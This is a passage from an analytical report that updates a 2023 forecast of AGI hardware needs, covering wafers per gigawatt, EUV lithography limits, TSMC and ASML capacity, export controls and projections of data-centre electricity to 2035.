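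Recent evidence narrows the range for existing agents to a factor of about 800, between the cheapest session and the median researcher's daily use. It narrows the range for AGI much less. The highest levels in that range are harder to defend than in 2023, though, because systems using less than a thousandth of the paper's brain estimate now do research tasks that take people several hours. The requirement also keeps changing. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Meanwhile, spending by OpenAI's median researcher rose 62 percent in one month.

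### Agent capacity against computing capacity

Operations per second are an imperfect measure of how much work a chip can do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Total raw computing capacity, measured as peak output in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The same amount of raw computing capacity could therefore serve about 1.8 times as many agents at the end of the year as at the start.

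The Russian technology site iXBT described Epoch AI's index in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on the size and speed of the chip's memory and the links between chips, as well as on arithmetic speed. Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the GB300, accounted for 73 percent of agent capacity but only 50 percent of peak computing.

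Agents need so much memory because they repeatedly reread their own history. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to AI models, in which stored context made up more than 85 percent of the tokens agents used. Reusing stored context takes much less computation than processing it again, but the chip still has to hold it in memory.

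The 4.6-fold growth is modelled, and in a test on the open model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the modelled throughput. Growth is also likely to slow. On Epoch AI's index, a GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, but the next chip, Rubin, has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. For a joint forecast, the finding means a need stated in operations can be wrong by a factor of two within a year, even if the agents do not change. The error affects both the wafer and power estimates, as long as the better chips use similar amounts of silicon and electricity.

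### How many wafers fill a gigawatt

The conversion from wafers to power takes one multiplication:

power per wafer = processors per wafer × watts per processor.

The power counted for each processor has to include its share of the server, the network and the cooling. The 2023 paper's sizing corresponds to 50 processors per wafer and 2 kilowatts per processor, or 100 kilowatts per wafer, so the processors from 10,000 wafers need one gigawatt. The 2 kilowatts is reasonable for the hardware of the time. Epoch AI lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle with about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts, which is about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

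Patel's figures for Rubin add up to 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, six times the 2023 ratio. That is 16 kilowatts per logic wafer, or about 8 processors per wafer instead of 50, at 2 kilowatts per processor. A Rubin processor contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, where the H100 has one, which would halve the number of processors per wafer to about 25. The remaining factor of three probably comes from faulty dies and from the other chips in the rack, such as general-purpose processors and network switches, which the simple formula leaves out.

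The two estimates count different things, so the change from 10,000 to 61,000 is a poor guide to the trend. Applying the same formula to successive Nvidia systems gives a fairer comparison. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list the maximum power of three generations of Nvidia's eight-processor servers, and the table adds the GB300 rack. The table assumes 50 large dies per wafer and leaves out the building's cooling.

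| Processor | Launch | Kilowatts per processor | Large dies per processor | Wafers per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 0.44 | 1 | 46,000 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.81 | 1 | 25,000 |
| H100 | 2023 | 1.4 | 1 | 15,000 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.0 | 2 | 20,000 |

Until 2023, each generation put more power through about the same area of silicon, so a gigawatt of chips required fewer wafers. The GB300 reversed this trend by spreading its power over two dies. The 2023 paper based its ratio of power to wafers on the chip with the highest power per unit area in the series, so it made the need for power look larger relative to wafers than earlier or later chips would have.

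Counting memory raises the number of wafers needed per gigawatt much more. Adding Patel's 170,000 memory wafers brings the total for a gigawatt of Rubin to 231,000, nearly three quarters of them memory. The 2023 forecast doesn't count memory wafers. If AI companies respond to heavier agent use by fitting more memory to each processor, each gigawatt will need more memory wafers even if the number of logic wafers stays the same.

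### The mismatch in the 2023 table

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use two different ratios of wafers to power. Most of their hardware estimates for AGI use 10,000 wafers per gigawatt, pairing 20,000 wafers with 2 GW, 300,000 with 30 GW, and 30 million with 3,000 GW. The exception is the top of their range for training, which pairs 1 billion wafers with 10,000 GW, or 100,000 wafers per gigawatt. Their probability table uses this second ratio in every row that gives exact amounts. It pairs 100,000 wafers with 1 GW, whereas the first ratio would give 10 GW.

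We can correct the pairing by keeping the wafer column, multiplying each power need by ten, and using the paper's odds for that larger amount.

| Wafers needed | Power in the paper's table | Both | Power at 10,000 wafers per GW | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 100,000 | under 1 GW | 98% | under 10 GW | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 GW | 98% | 10 GW | 94% |
| 1 million | 10 GW | 86% | 100 GW | 60% |
| 10 million | 100 GW | 34% | 1,000 GW | 17% |
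| 100 million | 1,000 GW | 3% | 10,000 GW | under 1% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 GW | under 1% | 100,000 GW | under 1% |
| over 1 billion | over 10,000 GW | under 1% | over 100,000 GW | under 1% |
| **Average** | | **46%** | | **38%** |

The joint probability falls from 46 to about 38 percent. The chance of enough power, taken alone, falls from 57 to 43 percent. Neither corrected figure appears in the paper.

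If instead the power column is right and the wafer column is ten times too high, 1 GW goes with 10,000 wafers, and the joint probability rises to 52 percent. The paper's sizing for the AGI workforce suggests that each column is partly wrong. The middle of its range, on a logarithmic scale, is 3 million wafers and 300 GW, while the middle row of the table has 10 million wafers and 100 GW. Lowering the wafer needs and raising the power needs by half a step each, with odds halfway between the neighbouring rows, gives about 45 percent. The 38 percent therefore applies if the wafer needs in the table are right.

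Patel's ratio of 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt falls between the paper's two ratios and is closer to the one in its table. At that ratio, 10 million wafers would require about 160 GW. Keeping the wafer column and interpolating the power odds gives a joint probability of about 44 percent. The table fits 2026 hardware better than the earlier sizing does.

### What changes the ratio

The number of wafers needed per gigawatt is the operations per second a gigawatt can power divided by the operations per second a wafer's chips can perform. If chips' energy efficiency improves faster than computing output per wafer, each gigawatt requires more wafers.

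Energy efficiency has been rising. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Together, these trends imply that operations per watt have grown about 1.4-fold a year. In an earlier Epoch AI dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, covering 2019 to 2025, performance grew 2.5-fold a year and power doubled each year, which implies a 1.25-fold annual gain in efficiency.

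Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a post on Nvidia's blog, says that racks of the company's newest system, Rubin, deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks when running agents. Epoch AI's 2.2-fold gain is per processor. For both figures to describe typical use, a Rubin processor would have to draw about a fourteenth of the power of a GB300, and it does not. "Up to" probably explains much of the gap, since a manufacturer can choose conditions that favor its newest product. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI systems, runs an independent test of how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt of measured power, at speeds users will accept. Results from that test would be a better basis for a power forecast than either number.

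Output per wafer is harder to track, because companies advertise performance per chip and per watt. Transistor density is only a partial guide, since better chip designs also raise output. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, density rose only 50 percent from the A100 to the H100, about 14 percent a year. If energy efficiency kept improving 1.4-fold a year and output per wafer rose only as fast as density, the number of wafers per gigawatt would grow about ninefold in ten years. If better designs raised output per wafer as fast as output per watt, the number would not change. Recent trends are also uneven. Epoch AI (2026) found that AI chips' performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell.

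The shorter a chip's life, the more wafers factories must make each year to keep a gigawatt running. At 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, a five-year life means replacing about 12,000 a year, and a three-year life about 20,000. Investors disagree about which is closer. According to Patel, the investor Michael Burry puts chip life at three years or less because newer chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. Patel replies that when chips are scarce, an old chip's price depends on the value of the work it can do. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to run over five years, and AI companies were signing new contracts for two-year-old ones at up to $2.40 an hour. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports a similar claim from Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, that customers renewing rentals of H100-generation chips agreed to pay up to twice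 their original rate.

Nvidia has an interest in saying that chips stay useful for longer, but the contracts support that claim for now. Keeping old chips in use reduces the need for new wafers but raises the need for power, because old chips do less computing per watt. An owner short of electricity therefore has an incentive to replace them early.

Cooling affects only the power side of the wafer-to-power ratio, and its effect is small. Supporting equipment and the building use about 1,000 of the 1,700 watts needed per H100. Cutting that 1,000 watts by a quarter would let a gigawatt run 17 percent more processors, which would need 17 percent more wafers. This could matter to an operator short of electricity, but it is small compared with a tenfold disagreement about the ratio.

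### When the two needs diverge

The link between the two needs weakens when forecasters can't predict which way the ratio will change. A change they can predict pairs each wafer need with a different power need, as in the corrected table, without weakening the link.

Suppose a gigawatt of AGI chips might take 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million wafers, with equal odds. The first ratio is the paper's usual sizing, the second is the one in its table, and the third could occur if energy efficiency improved much faster than compute per wafer. Keeping the table's wafer needs and calculating power needs from each ratio gives joint probabilities of 38, 46 and 49 percent, which average 44. The overall chances of enough wafers and enough power remain 51 and 57 percent, so the joint probability falls from 46 to 44 percent only because the two needs are less closely linked. Multiplying the two overall chances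 would still give 29 percent. A hundredfold uncertainty about the ratio therefore removes only about a tenth of the gap between the joint estimate and the simple product, because the uncertainty about how much compute AGI requires is so much larger.

The number of wafers per gigawatt matters far more to someone who already knows how many wafers AGI needs. If AGI needs 10 million, the chance of having enough wafers and power is 17 percent at 10,000 wafers per gigawatt, because AGI would need 1,000 GW. At 1 million wafers per gigawatt, the chance rises to 48 percent, because 10 GW would be enough.

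## How many AI chip wafers can be made by the mid-2030s?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started their wafer forecast from an estimate that Nvidia used about 20,000 wafers a year. By 2025, Nvidia was using about 280,000. How far output can rise by the mid-2030s depends on how fast manufacturers can add factories, packaging lines and memory, and in the longer run on the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes.

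### Wafer use in 2025 and 2026

Chipmakers made about 3.8 million leading-edge logic wafers in 2025, about 50 percent more than in 2024. This total is the sum of the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its tracker of chip components. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from 3- and 5-nanometre chips by an estimated price of $17,500 to $20,000 a wafer, then scales up the result to include other companies, which hold roughly 10 percent of the market. Its quarterly estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafer output are 4 to 13 percent higher than those of SemiAnalysis, the research firm that Patel founded.

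| | 2024 | 2025 | Share used by four AI chip designers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 nm logic wafers | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 10% |
| CoWoS packaging, wafers a month at year-end | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% |
| HBM sales | $18 billion | $35 billion | 90% |

The four designers are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Their 10 percent comes to about 380,000 logic wafers, up from about 180,000 the year before. The total for AI is higher, because the tracker behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and several smaller designers.

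In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put Nvidia's share of wafers at about 0.5 percent and concluded that taking wafers from phones and laptops could in theory raise its output a hundredfold. Much less can be gained that way now. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, the newest chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Meta are all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre family, which AMD already uses. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports that AI takes just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output and that SemiAnalysis projects this will reach 86 percent. At 60 percent, taking every remaining 3-nanometre wafer from other customers would raise AI's supply only 1.7-fold, and any further growth would have to come from new capacity.

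SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC made 385,000 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. If output stayed at that rate throughout 2026, the same share would give AI about 900,000 wafers of this class alone. Output has probably grown since then. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026), a Japanese report on TSMC's results, puts 3-nanometre chips at a third of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Total revenue was $46.7 billion, so 3-nanometre chips brought in at most $15 billion, compared with $8 billion in late 2025, though higher prices may explain part of the rise. The 900,000 covers a wider range of chips than the 380,000 for 2025, since "AI-related" probably includes the general-purpose processors and network chips in AI servers.

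### How long new capacity takes

Packaging has expanded faster than any other stage. The four designers used 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS capacity around the end of 2024. TSMC then roughly doubled that capacity in a year, and the designers' share fell to 84 percent by late 2025. According to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI, capacity will reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about seven times its level at the end of 2023.

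Memory became scarce as the packaging shortage eased. By the last quarter of 2025 the four designers were taking 97 percent of the world's HBM, partly because each chip now carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, while the H100 has 80. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and reports that large customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and even for its lithography machines. Memory makers are responding by buying more equipment. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) puts this year's growth in lithography sales to them at about 75 percent.

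A new logic fab takes longer, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed three to five years for one. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab is finished, and the company is now installing the machines, with production due in the third quarter of 2027. Equipping and testing the fab therefore takes around a year after construction ends. In October 2026 TSMC also announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, for production in the first half of 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). Less than two years from announcement to production is close to the best case, since TSMC already runs this process and has suppliers and trained staff nearby.

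A new process also starts slowly. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in the last quarter of 2025. They brought in 3 percent of its sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC plans to more than double 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. Part of any ramp is raising yield, the proportion of dies on a wafer that work. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 50 to 85 percent at advanced nodes, with larger dies at the lower end, so AI processors have lower yields than phone chips. Better yields give more chips per wafer, which a forecast that counts only wafers misses.

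Chipmakers also have to wait for the machines that go inside a fab. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recorded lead times of up to 30 months for some tools in late 2022. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, is now taking orders for delivery in 2028, and some customers want to order for 2030. After building and testing a machine, ASML takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer, and reassembles and tests it there, which Patel says takes many months.

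TSMC is spending heavily to shorten these waits. It has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026, and Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* (2026) reports that it is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, instead of the usual four or five. Analysts expect it to spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. Intel and Samsung provide some supply outside TSMC, and both had 2-nanometre products on the market in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

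SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to keep falling short of demand for at least two more years. *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, from the analyst firm Creative Strategies, estimates the shortfall at 20 to 25 percent. It also explains why TSMC doesn't simply build more fabs. A fab costs about $30 billion and loses money if it runs below 75 to 80 percent of capacity, so TSMC has to be confident that customers will still fill it four years later.

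### The lithography ceiling

The number of fabs can grow only as fast as the supply of machines that go into them. The scarcest of these machines is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tool, which prints the finest layers of a chip by projecting patterned light onto the wafer. Only ASML makes it. Patel calculates in four steps an upper limit on AI chip production from the number of these tools.

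1. Each of the 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic in a gigawatt of Rubin chips passes through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million exposures. The 5-nanometre logic and the memory bring the total to about 2 million.
2. A tool exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90 percent of the time, which gives nearly 600,000 exposures a year. One gigawatt of chips a year therefore occupies about 3.5 tools.
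3. Chip makers had 250 to 300 EUV tools in early 2026. Patel expected ASML to add about 70 that year and 80 the next, rising to 100 a year by 2030, for a total of around 700.
4. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, if every tool worked on nothing else.

At 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts a year would require about 12 million wafers, around thirty times as many as the four designers used in 2025.

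Patel thinks the number of tools is hard to change because so many specialists contribute to each machine. A laser has to hit each falling droplet of tin three times to produce the light. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that focus it, about 18 for each tool, and Patel guesses fewer than a thousand people there do this work. He also says suppliers have been reluctant to expand because few of them believe AI demand will grow as much as AI companies expect.

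Patel thought that even an aggressive expansion would bring ASML to only a little over 100 EUV tools a year by 2030, but the company may now pass that figure in 2028. In July, ASML (2026) said it would raise capacity for its standard EUV tools by 30 percent in 2027, from about 65 in 2026, and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. Tom's Hardware calculates that this would mean about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, and reports that ASML now considers even that too few and is studying a larger increase. The ceiling for 2030 rises less than annual output does, because the tools already installed make up much of the total.

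The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its rows are calculations from these figures, and none of them is a published forecast.

| Assumption | EUV tools at end of 2030 | AI chips a year (GW) | Logic wafers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures, every tool on AI | 700 | 200 | 12 million |
| ASML reaches 110 tools a year in 2028 and stays there | 755 | 215 | 13 million |
| ASML keeps growing 30 percent a year to 2030 | 865 | 245 | 15 million |
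| Patel's tools, twice the exposures an hour | 700 | 400 | 24 million |
| Patel's tools, a quarter more exposures per gigawatt | 700 | 160 | 10 million |
| Patel's tools, 60 percent of them on AI | 700 | 120 | 7 million |

Tool speed matters most. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour, far below the rated speed of ASML's current model (230) or the next one, due in early 2027 (260). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed 160. Patel says he left out speed improvements to keep the sum simple, and ASML also sells upgrades that make installed tools faster. But actual output supports a low figure. If every leading-edge logic wafer of 2025 had needed 20 exposures, they would have required about 77 million in total, while 275 tools running at Patel's speed could have made more than 160 million. Memory, older processes, newly delivered machines and, surely, some lost time account for the difference. A ceiling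 based on rated speeds would be three times his and much further from what fabs have achieved.

The ceiling could be lower if each wafer needs more exposures. In its account of its second quarter, ASML said that the latest generations of chips need more lithography, both EUV and the older kind, but it gave no figure for the increase. Its newer High-NA tools print finer detail, so one exposure can replace several ordinary ones. These tools will matter late, however, because Intel and Samsung plan to use them in production from 2028 and TSMC only from 2030 or 2031.

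Chip makers could also return to older fabs, which make 7-nanometre chips with little or no EUV. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that this could add 50 to 100 gigawatts. Dylan Patel replied that it might happen if computing became valuable enough, but that such chips would be much worse than their arithmetic speed suggests, because a large model runs on many chips at once and loses time whenever data moves between them. He said that on some models Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform about twenty times better than the earlier Hopper generation, although their raw speed would suggest only a two- or threefold gain. Much of that gap comes from better networking, which a newly designed 7-nanometre chip could partly copy, so the example supports his point but doesn't establish how much worse such chips would be.

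Funding would probably limit production before the supply of chipmaking machines did. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion, so building 200 gigawatts a year would cost $10 trillion a year. He estimates that the whole AI supply chain will spend about $1 trillion in 2026. The price per gigawatt includes large profit margins for chip designers, which could shrink, but even at half the price, AI would have to earn several trillion dollars a year to justify building that much.

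### Export controls and China's own supply

US export controls have so far changed who gets chips more than how many the world makes. Restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect at the end of 2024. Chinese buyers stockpiled beforehand, and Samsung alone shipped them about 7 million memory stacks that December. Sales to China then collapsed, and US designers bought the memory instead. This is one reason their share of the world's supply rose from 66 percent in 2024 to 90 percent in 2025.

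Some chips did go unused, at least for a time. Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 processors, which it had designed for the Chinese market, when the US government restricted them in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the write-down covered 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia also held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably intended for Chinese customers. At 50 processors a wafer, these two stocks took about 27,000 wafers to make, or 7 percent of what the four designers used in 2025.

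The controls on machinery matter more for the 2030s. Chinese chip makers cannot buy EUV tools or ASML's most advanced machines for deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older technology. They make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times on DUV tools, which uses more machine time per wafer. Permitted sales to China still provide about 20 percent of ASML's revenue, but the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could restrict them further. Patel thinks China may have some EUV tools of its own by 2030.

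China's output therefore adds to the totals given above, but it is hard to say by how much, because Epoch AI tracks neither Huawei nor Cambricon, the leading Chinese designers. A forecaster also can't simply add the two supplies together, because export controls may still divide the market in 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare AGI's needs with one world total. If the market is still divided, an American or a Chinese developer could use only part of that total, and the same number of wafers would be less likely to be enough.

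### The 2023 odds against current output

Few of the published figures for the 2030s come with probabilities. Patel's 200 gigawatts is a limit for a single year. ASML has described its plans only as far as 2028, TSMC has said in general terms that it will spend more in 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, and the packaging estimates stop at the end of 2026. Epoch AI gives 90 percent confidence intervals, but only for past production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give probabilities for annual output about 15 years after they wrote, so their table can be compared with what has happened since.

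They calculated how fast Nvidia's 20,000 wafers a year would have to grow to supply each level of need over a five-year chip life. The last column below repeats the calculation, starting from the 380,000 wafers that the four designers used in 2025 and running to 2038.

| Wafers needed | Output needed a year | Growth needed from 20,000 | Odds in 2023 | Growth needed from 2025 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
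| 100,000 | 20,000 | 0% | 99% | already reached |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 17% | 90% | already reached |
| 10 million | 2 million | 36% | 50% | 14% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 58% | 10% | 36% |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 85% | 5% | 62% |

Nvidia alone passed the annual rate for the 1-million level in 2025, about 13 years early. If the estimate of 20,000 wafers for 2022 was right, its wafer use grew about 140 percent a year, not 17. The paper called that estimate very rough, but an error of two- or threefold would not change the result. The four designers used about 560,000 wafers in 2024 and 2025 together, and even if annual use stopped growing, the total in use would pass 1 million in early 2027.

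Passing the rate shows that industry can make that many wafers, but it does not mean that the computing needed for AGI at that level already exists. The paper counts the need in the much better chips it expects by 2038, which still have to be developed. Better chips have been adding to computing capacity alongside the growth in wafers. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while the four designers' wafer use grew about 2.1-fold in 2025.

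The 10-million level now looks likely. The 2 million wafers a year it needs would fill about 33 gigawatts of data centres, a sixth of Patel's ceiling for 2030. The paper estimates that a large fab makes 500,000 wafers a year, so four fabs would be enough. At $30 billion each, they would cost $120 billion, less than two years of TSMC's expected spending. Memory would be harder to supply, at about 5.6 million wafers a year, and the finished data centres would cost about $1.6 trillion a year at today's prices. That is more than the industry spends now, but not by a wide margin for a world that already knows how to build AGI, which the paper's odds assume. The paper covers the risk of war, including one over Taiwan, in a separate step. Leaving that risk aside, odds of about 90 percent seem more reasonable than 50.

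The 100-million level is less clearly out of reach than the 2023 odds imply. It would need 20 million wafers a year and about 1,150 EUV tools at Patel's speed. If ASML held production at 110 a year from 2028 and no tools retired, the world would have about 1,300 by the end of 2035 and 1,600 by 2038. AI would need around 70 percent of the 2038 total, or about half that share if the tools ran twice as fast. The tools could exist, but data centres on that scale would cost $16 trillion a year at current prices. Both the original 10 percent and a higher estimate of 25 percent are defensible. At 1 billion wafers, AI would need more than 11,000 tools, seven times the projected 2038 total, so the paper's 5 percent makes sense only as an allowance for AI transforming manufacturing.

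Raising the odds to 99 percent for 1 million wafers and 90 percent for 10 million lifts the paper's average chance of enough wafers from 51 to 58 percent. From there, setting the odds for 100 million to 25 percent gives 60 percent, while cutting the two highest levels to zero gives 57. Production news alone can't raise the average much further, because the three highest levels of need carry three-sevenths of the weight and current expansion plans fall well short of all three.

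## How much electricity can AI data centres get by the mid-2030s?

AI data centres passed 10 GW of capacity around 2025. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 95 percent chance that this level would be within reach by 2043. Current projections put AI capacity above 100 GW by 2030. Growth from then to the mid-2030s depends on how fast utilities and developers can build power plants and power lines and connect them to new sites.

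### Energy, capacity and AI's share

Forecasters measure data-centre electricity in two ways. Capacity, in gigawatts (GW), is the most a site can draw at one moment. Consumption, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the energy it uses over a period, usually a year. A site that drew 1 GW continuously for a year would use 8.76 TWh.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, estimates both the consumption and the capacity of data centres. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts consumption by all the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, an average draw of 55 GW. Their capacity is now 120 GW, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, a Tom's Hardware article on the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. Data centres therefore draw about half of what they could, even allowing for the year between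 the two figures. One reason is that operators fill a building with servers gradually and often reserve a larger grid connection than they need at first. A forecaster who confuses average draw with capacity can be wrong by a factor of two. The 2023 paper multiplies a number of chips by the maximum power each one needs, so its figures are closer to capacity.

AI accounts for a minority of this load, and estimates of its share differ. IEA (2026) expects "AI-focused" data centres, which have large numbers of servers built around AI chips, to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than triple their 2025 level. That implies at most 155 TWh in 2025, or an average draw of at most 18 GW. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, assumed only 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide for 2025. Average draw can't exceed capacity, so the two figures must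 measure different things. AI-focused sites also contain ordinary servers, and EPRI's figure rests on estimates for mid-2024 and the start of 2025, before much of that year's construction.

Satellite images give a more direct count. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA tracked 93 purpose-built AI data centres, whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026. The IEA expects them to reach about 50 GW when complete. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle is among the largest, with about 1.1 GW. Because AI chips also run in many smaller and older buildings, total AI capacity in late 2026 must be above 17 GW.

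### Projections for 2030 and 2035

The IEA's projection of data centre electricity use in 2030 has changed little since April 2025, when it was 945 TWh. It was 950 TWh a year later and 1,000 TWh in November 2026. The IEA says the projection has stayed stable because, although investment has boomed, shortages of memory, packaging, transformers and grid connections limit how many data centres developers can finish by 2030.

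Projections for 2035 are much further apart. The IEA's central case in 2025 was about 1,200 TWh, as Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030* (2025) reported. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects 2,354 TWh, or 7 percent of the world's electricity demand. Part of the gap arises because the forecasts were made 19 months apart, and the IEA now says that growth after 2030 could exceed its central case as suppliers relieve today's shortages and AI agents spread. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as agents and video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Small errors in forecasting either trend would compound over the nine years to 2035.

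BloombergNEF's forecast for US data centres in 2035 rose from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW in December 2025 and 194 GW in July 2026. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports the July forecast, which is equal to 20 percent of the country's power. The 194 GW is probably capacity rather than average load, because a load of that size running all year would use 1,700 TWh. That would be 72 percent of BloombergNEF's total for data centres worldwide, compared with a US share of 45 percent in 2024.

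| Forecast | What it covers | Year | Consumption (TWh) | Average draw (GW) | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, November 2026 | All data centres, world | 2030 | 1,000 | 114 | 240 |
| EPRI, August 2025 | AI only, world | 2030 | – | – | 120–140 |
| IEA, April 2025 | All data centres, world | 2035 | 1,200 | 137 | – |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | All data centres, world | 2035 | 2,354 | 269 | – |
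| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | All data centres, US | 2035 | – | – | 194 |

The average draws are calculated from the consumption figures. The IEA also expects AI to take about 75 percent of the 120 GW that developers will add by 2030. Adding those 90 GW to the 17 GW at the sites the IEA already tracks gives at least 107 GW of AI capacity, which is consistent with EPRI's estimate.

Two of these forecasts are not fully independent of the chip forecast. The IEA bases its projection on server shipments, and notes that high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. EPRI derived its 120 GW figure by dividing the 2.3-fold annual growth in Nvidia's installed computing by a 1.4-fold annual gain in efficiency. Its 140 GW figure assumes that chip production grows 70 percent a year. Both organisations are mainly estimating how much electricity the chips would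 use if it were available. A forecaster who treats these figures as the supply of power, then multiplies the probability of enough power by the probability of enough chips, counts the limits on chip production twice.

### From a plan to a live connection

A developer who wants a gigawatt needs permits, a building, a power station with spare output, a line to carry the electricity, and transformers to lower its voltage for use on site. The grid operator also has to agree to the connection. Much of this work can overlap, so the slowest step determines when the data centre can start running.

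| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data-centre building | 2–3 years |
| Solar or wind farm | 1–5 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years, up to 5 for the largest |
| High-voltage line or substation | 4–6 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years for delivery |
| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places |
| Regional grid expansion | 10–15 years |

The times for turbines and grid connections come from the IEA, and the one for solar and wind comes from Tom's Hardware. The times for buildings, lines and regional plans come from *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, an article in the Italian news magazine Panorama. According to the same article, transformers used to arrive in 6 to 12 months. Gas turbines have also become scarcer, with orders up 70 percent in 2025. A finished data centre can therefore go years without power unless its owner secured the connection first.

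The connection takes so long partly because the grid operator has to study whether the network can carry each new load safely and which upgrades it would need. Power stations go through similar studies, so a surge in requests from data centres also delays the generators that would supply them. In Texas, requests from large users, about three-quarters of them data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW.

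Most of those projects will never be built, and the IEA says that not all will go ahead. Some operators now ask applicants for larger deposits and proof that they are ready to build, and connect the projects that are most ready first. Removing speculative requests shortens the queue for everyone else but adds no power lines or power stations. The IEA says that planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need more power than the peak demand their grids can support.

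Permits are the least predictable step. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth an estimated $98 billion, according to figures the IEA cites from the research group Data Center Watch. But at least 37 US states offer data centres tax incentives, and the federal government has tried to speed up permits.

These delays matter much more for 2030 than for the mid-2030s. A developer who applies for a connection today might wait until 2036 in the slowest places, which would still leave seven years before the paper's 2043 deadline. It is harder to know how much to order. Utilities and turbine makers expand only for demand they expect to last, so if AI suddenly needed more power, data centres would have to wait the full lead time for it.

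### Ways around the queue

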